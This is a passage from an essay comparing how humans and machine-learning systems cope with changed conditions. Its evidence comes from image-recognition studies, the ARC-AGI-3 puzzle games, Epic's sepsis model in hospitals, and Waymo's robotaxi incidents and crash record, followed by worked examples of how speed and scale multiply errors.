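The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. These networks easily beat people on the distortion they were trained on, but training on one distortion seldom helped with another. The starkest result involved two kinds of noise, one that changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount and one that turns random pixels black or white. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture, including one of these kinds of noise, correctly classified only 11 to 14 per cent of pictures with the other. Guessing would have given about 6 per cent, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70 per cent.

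This is good evidence that the premise held for the networks of 2018. Many of the distortions were new to the participants too, but people can recognise things through unfamiliar interference, such as confetti at their first carnival parade. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Geirhos and colleagues did not formally test people on the black-and-white noise. They relied on informal impressions that it was about as hard as the other kind.

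Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models now matched or beat people on 12 of the sets. People still led on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all five, fine texture is missing or misleading, so the viewer has to rely on overall shape.

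The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard networks were trained on about a million photographs, and the more robust ones on 14 million to 940 million. One network trained on 300 million beat people by a large margin on average.

OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, came close to people both in accuracy and in which pictures it got wrong. To find out why, the researchers had CLIP relabel the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, the collection most of the other networks were trained on, and trained an ordinary network on the new labels. This did not make the network more robust. Applying CLIP's training method to an ordinary network design also gave poor results. The benefit seems to have come from the method and the design together.

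Part of CLIP's advantage may be familiarity. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably trained on more grey and low-contrast pictures than the other networks, but was unlikely to have trained on many of the stranger distortions. An operator benefits in either case, as long as the next change resembles something in the training data. Preparing a model for one kind of change can also make it worse at another. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading alterations lost 50 per cent of their accuracy when pictures were turned on their side.

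### New photographs of the same kind

Few real cameras produce pictures like these, so new ordinary photographs are a fairer test of everyday change. In 2019 researchers built ImageNetV2, which has ten new photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and was meant to match the original test set. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year comparing models with five people on both sets. The five people needed training because the categories include more than a hundred dog breeds.

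The five people were equally accurate on the old and new photographs, while every model did worse on the new ones. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best person overall. On the 590 categories of objects, human accuracy was 4 per cent higher than the best model's on the original photographs and 10 per cent higher on the new ones. Five people are a small sample, but the result supports the premise more directly than the tests with distortions do, because nobody had designed the new photographs to be difficult.

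The models lost less accuracy than the usually quoted figures suggest. Models trained on ImageNet scored 11 to 14 per cent lower on the new set, but *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of this drop to photographs with several valid labels, which are more common there. If a photograph shows a keyboard on a desk and the official label is "desk", a model that answers "keyboard" is marked wrong. But Shankar and colleagues had already listed all the valid labels for each of 40,000 images, so images with several valid labels don't explain away the drop they found.

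### A scale based on human difficulty

Xu and colleagues returned to the pictures and human answers from the 2021 study with a different way of measuring distortion. A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common unit, so they measured each distortion by how much it lowered people's accuracy. They first converted each accuracy *a* to

logit(*a*) = ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)],

which spreads out values close to 100 per cent. The difficulty score is then

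Δ = (average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on ordinary pictures) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of people's logits on ordinary pictures. On ordinary pictures the average was 2.14, which corresponds to about 89 per cent accuracy, and *s* was 0.28. Those two figures give the following scores.

| Accuracy on distorted pictures | Logit | Difficulty score Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
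| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing among 16 answers) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

The data covered 65 conditions, each a single type of distortion at one strength. In seven of them, including sketches and pictures turned on their side, people did not do measurably worse than on ordinary pictures, though with only four people per condition the study could have missed small losses. In 11 conditions people did no better than guessing. The researchers left the hardest group out of their comparison with models because nothing recognisable remained in the pictures, and sorted most of the others into a moderate and a severe group.

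The scale makes different distortions comparable, but it measures difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. A road in thick fog is familiar but hard to see, while a drawing in a new style may be unfamiliar but easy to recognize. And if inputs count as unfamiliar only when people do badly on them, then people cannot, by definition, be robust to unfamiliar inputs. The scale can therefore be used to test whether models fail where people fail, but not whether people or models cope better with novelty itself.

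The 31 models were typically more accurate than people on ordinary and barely distorted pictures, but people often did better under severe blur. Severely reducing the contrast, or removing everything but fine detail, changed the ranking of people and models much less. Because the models were more accurate to begin with, a model could lose more accuracy than a person and still make fewer mistakes.

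People's accuracy also varied less from one type of distortion to another, whereas a model could do very well on one and very badly on the next. This is a problem for an operator who doesn't know which distortion to expect, even if the model's average accuracy across all of them is as good as a person's.

People agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than they agreed with almost any model. Xu and colleagues suggest that a moderate distortion mostly affects pictures that were already a little ambiguous, and often makes one particular wrong answer look plausible, which misleads several people. On this account, people rely on much the same visual features, while models rely partly on different ones. Under severe distortion, people's mistakes varied more from person to person, as each guessed from what little was left of the picture.

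The researchers inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not directly test which features anyone used. Shared experience might also explain some of the agreement. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of different designs trained on the same pictures agreed more about errors than two networks of the same design trained on different pictures. Human agreement is high only compared with agreement between people and models. In the 2020 measurements of error consistency, two networks agreed with each other more than people did.

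Models similar to CLIP, which learn from images and text together, made the most human-like errors at both levels of difficulty. Another family, vision transformers, was often more accurate, but its errors were the least human-like under moderate distortion. None of the 31 models tested was a current general-purpose model, so the results don't rule out that the newest systems make more human-like errors.

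### Pictures selected because models fail on them

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, searched automatically for plausible pictures that models get wrong. The search starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten changes that add another object, alter the dragonfly's appearance or move it to a different setting. A filter removes captions that don't read naturally, an image generator draws the rest, and a detector discards any picture in which it finds no dragonfly. ResNet-50, an older network, then labels the remaining pictures, and the one it handles worst becomes the starting point for another round. After three rounds the dragonfly may be perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

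Accuracy fell by about 45 per cent in image classification and by about 23 per cent in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Unaltered generated pictures lowered accuracy by 1 per cent at most, so the pictures' artificial look did not cause these drops.

Eight stronger classifiers also did much worse on pictures that the search had chosen using only ResNet-50's mistakes. When the researchers repeated the search with other networks, the same version of a picture was often the hardest for six different ones. The most common change was an added hot-air balloon. Three models not used in the search were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on those versions than on other versions of the same pictures. One odd object can apparently mislead models with different designs and training methods.

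Sivakumar and colleagues asked seven people to look at 699 generated pictures and report whether they could see the right object, a model's wrong answer, both or neither. Most of the pictures contained the right object. But the question named that object, which made it much easier than choosing among 1,000 labels, a task the people were not given.

The same check showed that the detector had accepted 79 pictures in which people could not see the right object, at least 13 per cent of all those it accepted. The selection step probably raises this share. If each of ten pictures has a 13 per cent chance of containing no dragonfly, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them contains none, and that picture is likely to be the one ResNet-50 is least likely to label "dragonfly". Part of the 45 per cent fall may therefore come from models being marked wrong for not naming an object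 that was not in the picture.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports how large this effect can be on ImageNetV2. A group of 36 models was right on 72 per cent of all the photographs, but on only 23 per cent of those selected by a strict screen for pictures that models fail on. On the screened photographs with verified labels, the models were right on 45 per cent. Bad labels accounted for 22 of the 49 percentage points that the models seemed to lose.

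Pictures chosen to fool machines cannot show that people are more robust, even if the labels are perfect. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues cropped or shrank photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. The last small reduction cut people's success rate by 71 percentage points and the machines' by 14. When other researchers used a machine's failures to choose the crops, the machine's success rate fell more than people's. In both experiments, the group whose failures were used to choose the pictures seemed less robust.

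### Games with unknown rules

All these tests changed the picture but not the correct answer. As argued in the previous section, broad training helps least when the relation between input and answer changes. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), comes closer to testing that situation. Players receive no instructions and must discover the rules, and even the goal, by trial and error. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so remembered facts are of little use.

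The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player takes. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, and *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for exceeding it is quadratic. A model that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September's results for a newer model, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the latest result in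 December.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What it can carry forward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | All leading models | Varies | Below 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Only notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Its earlier reasoning | 100% |

The higher September score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the gap also means an operator who chooses the wrong setting can lose more than a third of the model's performance.

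Smaller systems have improved as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. The model tries a few actions at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It learns each game from these files and its recent history, without being retrained on that game.

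People's results varied from game to game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two testers beat each one, usually out of about ten. The foundation recruited 458 people from the general public and gave them one attempt at each game. On the 25 public games, testers reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten testers finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The standard for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it, so an average tester would score below 100 per cent.

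GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games. The best models now learn new rules in puzzles of this kind faster than most people do.

That is strong evidence against the idea that learned systems cannot adapt, but the games make adapting easier than it often is in practice. A player knows from the start that there are unknown rules to find, can experiment without hurting anyone, and soon sees the result of each action. The program in the pharmacy example has none of these advantages, and each failed experiment would give a patient the wrong dose. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed, predictable rules and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

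Success on well-defined tests also doesn't guarantee success on ordinary work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models attempted tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The tasks did not test a change in conditions, so the result is only a reason not to read too much into a score of 100 per cent.

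### What the comparisons leave out

The time limit in the picture tests limited how well people did. Geirhos and colleagues set it at a fifth of a second to make the comparison with single-pass networks fair, and they acknowledge that people might do better with longer. A radiologist can study a scan for minutes, so the results probably understate how robust radiologists are. The results may be more accurate for a driver who glimpses something in the road.

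Other conditions favoured people. The participants sat in a darkened room, had passed an eyesight test and had nothing else to attend to. A nurse at the end of a night shift may cope much less well with an unfamiliar display. Tiredness doesn't affect models, and these studies did not measure how much it affects people. The 90 participants in 2021 also averaged about 950 answers each, so they had time to get used to the distortions.

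The picture tests required one of 16 answers for every picture, so nobody could ask for help or decline to answer. A pharmacist who finds a label confusing can phone the supplier before handing over the tablets. The measured human error rates don't reflect this kind of caution. A model can also pass a case to someone else, but only if its operator has set this up and the model detects when a case needs it.

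Researchers also tend to choose tasks that people already do well. Almost everyone has been recognising dogs and chairs all their life, and the ARC Prize Foundation dropped or revised games that its testers found too hard. In the comparison by Shankar and colleagues, people did better than the models on objects, so the models that matched the best people overall must have done better on the remaining 410 categories, which include dog breeds that take special study to tell apart. Much of the work that organisations give to learned systems, such as spotting fraud in millions of payments, is more like identifying dog breeds than recognising chairs. These experiments provide little evidence that people would cope better than machines when the inputs to such work change.

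## Deployed systems when conditions changed

Hospitals and robotaxi companies have kept machine-learning systems running as real-world conditions changed. Their records are harder to interpret than an experiment because several things usually changed at once and people seldom did the same task alongside the machine. But the records include how long failures lasted and who noticed them.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

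Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a machine-learning model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In this case, conditions changed when Epic's sepsis model moved from the company's own test data to other hospitals. Researchers measure such models by the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside evaluations of the model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

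One suspected reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions may have partly reflected their suspicions. Correction was slow. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites outside evaluations from 2021 onwards, three years after the release, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

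Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For each system, they found the score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Accuracy measure (0.5 is guessing) | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
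|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, where the old version's performance had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same alert score still meant different things across sites. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, with no sign of a problem on the screen.

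Some of the variation probably reflects harder cases rather than a fragile model. The two weaker results came from large specialist hospitals, where patients have more complicated illnesses and sepsis more often develops after admission. Doctors may also find those cases harder.

In the cases the new model caught, it typically gave its warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. The comparison with doctors is limited because the study counted as sepsis only cases that doctors eventually tested and treated, so it could not reveal any they missed altogether.

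### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The first version of the model was running in many hospitals when the pandemic began. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
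| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan saw the alerts all day and complained that there were too many. The hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, which was a fairly quick correction.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so it is less clear that the model had become inaccurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. Even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share of patients with an alert would have risen to 14 per cent. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. But the hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment.

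COVID-19 was new to doctors too. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, followed patients at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. The death rate among patients with sepsis from COVID-19 fell from 33.4 per cent in the first quarter to 14.9 per cent in the last, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5 per cent. Doctors presumably learned to treat the disease better, but vaccines and changes in the virus probably also helped, so the fall doesn't measure how fast doctors adapted.

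CSET describes a University of Washington model of COVID-19 deaths, partly based on machine learning, that policymakers used widely and that was repeatedly wrong. Lockdowns were changing how many people fell ill, and changes in testing were altering the data that went into the model. Most of the forecasting models that worked predicted only five days ahead.

### Models that age

Conditions can also change gradually. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on progressively later data without retraining. Performance declined as the model aged in 91 per cent of cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly.

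The 91 per cent figure is the share of model and data combinations that got worse by any amount. The hospital data concerned operations rather than diagnosis, and regular retraining might have prevented much of the decline. The study did not test people on the same predictions, so it is evidence that learned models get worse over time, but not that they do so faster than human judgement.

A medical model in daily use is harder to study because it changes the data that researchers would use to check it. Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert can help make its own prediction look correct. An alert can also look wrong because it led to early treatment that prevented the sepsis it predicted. The researchers found no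 change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small in their hospitals. They say the general problem is widely recognised but has no standard solution.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis were operating in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of the city and the traffic lights there went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this approach had worked in smaller power cuts.

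Sending requests to remote staff worked again at first. As the blackout continued into the evening, more robotaxis sent requests and the staff fell behind, a company manager told city supervisors at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. Cars waiting for an answer stood still in traffic, and some blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre.

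Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to company data reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025), so some must have stopped more than once. Some accounts mistakenly describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

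The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo suspended its service that evening, and crews had to retrieve about 60 cars by hand.

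The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. There was about one long stop for every four or five crossings, though some stops may have happened elsewhere, such as behind another stalled car. The driving software mostly handled the change. The weak point was the fallback, because every car was sending requests to the same small group of remote operators at once. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. It has since updated the fleet so that it can notify cars of a regional power cut, and they can then cross dark signals without sending a request.

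Human drivers don't seem to have managed well either. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the number of traffic lights that were out, and police had to direct traffic. The company has an interest in that explanation, but it is plausible. Nobody has published a count of the human-driven cars that got stuck or blocked an ambulance.

### School buses and closed lanes

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights stop flashing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

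School buses had stayed the same, but a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September used a new method to predict what other road users intend. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo was in the bus's way, and the car moved off. As with Google Flu Trends, a change the company made in one place made the inputs less reliable for something that had worked before.

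Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company finished repairing the 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the document does not give that rate.

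Waymo has had more lasting trouble with closed motorway lanes. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, as one had done eight days earlier. The company restricted motorway driving, improved the cars' information about closures, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

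Waymo stopped motorway driving again, changed the software, and returned the cars to motorways from 25 June. By October they were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, one of the cases that prompted California to act.

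California banned Waymo's cars from its motorways starting on 11 November. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) quotes the state's finding of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then withdrew from motorways across the country. Both of Waymo's November recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One dealt with closed lanes. The other dealt with cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and Waymo had no repair for this problem by the end of the month.

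A central repair can reach every copy at once, but the problem came back after two rounds of repairs to this fleet. The incidents came in clusters, with five cars on one day and seven on another, as one would expect when cars with the same software meet the same roadworks. Human drivers can also share a mistake when one follows another into a closed lane, so clustering alone doesn't distinguish machine errors from human ones.

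On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The interim remedy, which restricted driving in bad weather and updated the maps, had reached all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, according to a follow-up letter from NHTSA.

These cases are only partial evidence about learned systems, because driving software combines learned models with written rules and the recall documents rarely identify which part failed.

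### The crash record

During the same period, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than people do. Waymo's own analysis covers 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas up to June 2026. It compares the cars with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The company also reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The published differences and percentages imply roughly these totals:

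| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |

Outside researchers found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

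A bias in the data large enough to cancel a reduction of 68 to 95 per cent seems unlikely. The more serious limitation is that the cars drive less in the conditions where the software has trouble, because Waymo suspended its service during the blackout, restricts it in bad weather and has now left the motorways. Many people still drive in storms, and their crashes count in the human figures. According to an earlier account of Waymo's method, its human benchmark is for ordinary roads rather than motorways, so we can learn little from the comparison about motorways, where the closed-lane incidents happened.

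Crash figures also leave out some kinds of harm. The 40-minute ambulance delay and the 12 school bus citations involved no collisions.

### One fatal decision in ten billion

These figures are relevant to alyssavance's estimate that human drivers make about one fatal decision in ten billion, assuming 100 decisions a mile. The post also gives the result as a percentage, but with one nine too many, which would mean one in 100 billion.

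The result depends directly on the number of decisions per mile, which is a guess. At ten decisions a mile, drivers would make one fatal decision in a billion. Comparing two drivers over the same distance avoids the problem, because it requires only their deaths or crashes per mile.

Readers objected that drivers also correct most of their slips. A driver who made a noticeable mistake every ten miles would cause only one death per 100 million miles if one such mistake in ten million killed someone. On this view, the low death rate reflects how well mistakes get caught as well as how rarely people make them.

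Engineers also deserve part of the credit for the human driving record. One reader mentioned tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel but crashed more, because a joystick makes it easy to give an extreme input by accident. Cars have steering wheels partly because they suit human hands, and roads have wide lanes and crash barriers for similar reasons. A machine that makes different mistakes may get less protection from these designs.

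Another reader pointed out that the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive person does much better than average. Someone replied that the average is still the right standard if robots replace all drivers. But robotaxis mostly replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober.

The post described self-driving cars as stuck and not yet deployed at large scale, though it predicted that AI would eventually match human reliability. Waymo's record has since made that description outdated. Its cars appear to be much safer than the average driver on the streets where it operates, as measured by serious injuries. The record on deaths is too short to settle the original comparison. At the human rate of one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have about 2.7 deaths in 271 million miles, but would still have about a 7 per cent chance of having none.

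### People on emptier roads

The human death rate isn't constant either. In 2020, the pandemic cut the distance Americans drove by about 11 per cent, but road deaths rose by about 7 per cent, to nearly 39,000, according to federal statistics. Deaths per 100 million miles rose by about a fifth, from 1.11 to 1.34. More drivers were speeding, drinking or not wearing seat belts.

Drivers had decades of experience, and less traffic should have made their task easier. They responded to the open road by taking more risks, and the death rate was still high in 2021. The change was also correlated, since millions of people who shared no software reacted to the same conditions in similar ways. Cautious people were more likely to stay at home, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, the increase is good evidence against assuming that human error rates stay steady when conditions change.

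### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports record failures but seldom record how often the system handled the same conditions correctly. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. That is about one in 90 closures if they encountered 1,000 in that period, but about one in 9,000 if they encountered 100,000. Without the total number of closures encountered, the incidents show that the fault recurred, but not that the cars handled roadworks worse than people do.

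The blackout is unusual because Waymo published the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but other important facts are missing. Three weeks after the blackout, the company had not said how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, SFCTA reports.

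Reports also favour failures that are easy to see. A robotaxi that drives around a police car on the hard shoulder ends up in a popular video. A sepsis model that ranks patients badly looks the same as one that ranks them well until somebody compares its scores with the patients' outcomes, and many hospitals install such models without checking them first. The reports may therefore understate how often learned systems fail in medicine, even if they make robotaxis look worse than they are.

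When a human driver enters roadworks and leaves without hitting anything, usually nobody records it, and regulators don't act against other drivers who might do the same. A fair comparison would need to count both human drivers and robotaxis passing the same closures, for example with roadside cameras.

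## How speed, scale and fragility combine

A change in conditions can make every copy of a system wrong at once, and the faster the system runs, the more wrong decisions it makes before someone corrects it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists shared models, data and operating conditions as sources of correlated errors. It adds that organisations that depend on one another can pass the errors on, even after the AI that started them has stopped running.

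For a single change, the earlier harm formula gives

extra errors = cases per day × rise in error rate × days until correction.

Speed and scale both raise the number of cases a system decides per day, and fragility is the rise in its error rate. The number of extra errors per day is the product of the two, so a system that decides ten times as many cases per day, and whose error rate rises three times as much, makes thirty times as many extra errors in the same number of days. If the error rate doesn't rise, there are no extra errors, however fast the system is.

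### An office after a change in the rules

As an example with invented figures, suppose an office decides 2,000 cases a day for 250 working days a year, and a new law changes the right answer in many of them. People normally get 5 per cent of cases wrong, but 15 per cent during the ten days it takes them to learn the new rules. A model normally gets 2 per cent wrong, but 30 per cent after the change until someone notices the errors and repairs the model.

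| | Errors on ordinary days | Errors after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 240 × 100 = 24,000 | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | 27,000 |
| Model, failure lasts 60 days | 190 × 40 = 7,600 | 60 × 600 = 36,000 | 43,600 |
| Model, failure lasts 5 days | 245 × 40 = 9,800 | 5 × 600 = 3,000 | 12,800 |

Without a failure, the model would make 10,000 errors in the year. Each day of failure adds 560, so its total would match the people's after about 30 days of failure. A test in ordinary conditions would show the same 2 per cent error rate whether the model went on to make 12,800 errors or 43,600.

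The more often conditions change, the faster the office has to notice.

| Changes | Errors by people per year | Length of each failure at which the model draws level |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 26,000 | 57 days |
| One a year | 27,000 | 30 days |
| Two a year | 29,000 | 17 days |
| Four a year | 33,000 | 10 days |
| Ten a year | 45,000 | 6 days |

The last column never falls below about three and a half days, because the people also make 2,000 extra errors while learning each change.

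Doubling the number of cases doubles the errors on both sides and leaves these break-even points unchanged. Higher volume adds the most harm when errors are corrected on a fixed schedule, because more of them build up before each correction. If the office relies on an audit every 20 working days, a model that decides 2,000 cases a day can make 11,200 extra errors before the audit, and one that decides 20,000 can make 112,000. If the office instead investigates as soon as it has found 2,800 extra errors, both models do the same damage, and the office catches the faster one in half a day and the slower one in five days.

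The example also shows how a common cause produces correlation. Suppose the model's errors are independent once the conditions are fixed. Over the year with the 60-day failure, the errors in two decisions made on the same day still have a correlation *ρ* of about 0.18, because the failure affects both decisions or neither. For the people, *ρ* is below 0.01.

Using several models would not necessarily reduce the total number of errors. If ten models each decided a tenth of the cases, and each failed once during the year, after a different change, together they would make as many errors as one model that decided all the cases and failed once for the same length of time. The errors would come in ten smaller batches, and whether that is better depends on how harm grows with the number of errors in a batch.

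### Many errors at once

Suppose the same office has an appeals team that can correct 200 wrong decisions a day, and everyone who receives a wrong decision appeals. A model whose failure lasts 30 days makes 26,800 errors in the year, almost exactly as many as the people make.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the year | 27,000 | 26,800 |
| Largest backlog of appeals | 1,000 | 12,000 |
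| Longest wait for a correction | 5 days | 60 days |
| Time to clear the backlog after the failure ends | 10 days | 75 days |

Appellants spend a combined 10,000 days in the queue because of the people's errors and 630,000 because of the model's. The total number of errors is the wrong measure for someone who can't pay the rent until their appeal succeeds.

Hospitals provide evidence that crowding does harm. In *Hospital load and increased COVID-19 related mortality in Israel*, Rossman, Meir and colleagues (2021) predicted patient deaths from age, sex and condition on admission. In two periods with more than 500 severely ill patients nationwide, 620 and 524 patients died within 14 days, compared with predictions of 483 and 381. In a quieter period in between, 209 died, compared with a prediction of 186. The excess appeared well before the country reached 800 severely ill patients, its health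 ministry's limit for adequate care.

French, Hulse and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that 12,000 excess deaths would follow within two weeks if intensive care units in the United States were 75 per cent full, and 80,000 if they were over capacity. That is nearly seven times as many deaths for about a third more patients. The steepness is partly an assumption, since regressions of this type normally have exponential growth built in. The wave of infection would also have caused some of these deaths even if beds had been available.

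*Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* found that in Ontario and Alberta, COVID-19 patients died at higher rates when hospitals were busier, but death rates for patients with five other conditions did not differ significantly. Adding beds only partly relieves crowding. *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* describes a hospital that added beds rapidly and was still overwhelmed because so many patients arrived together.

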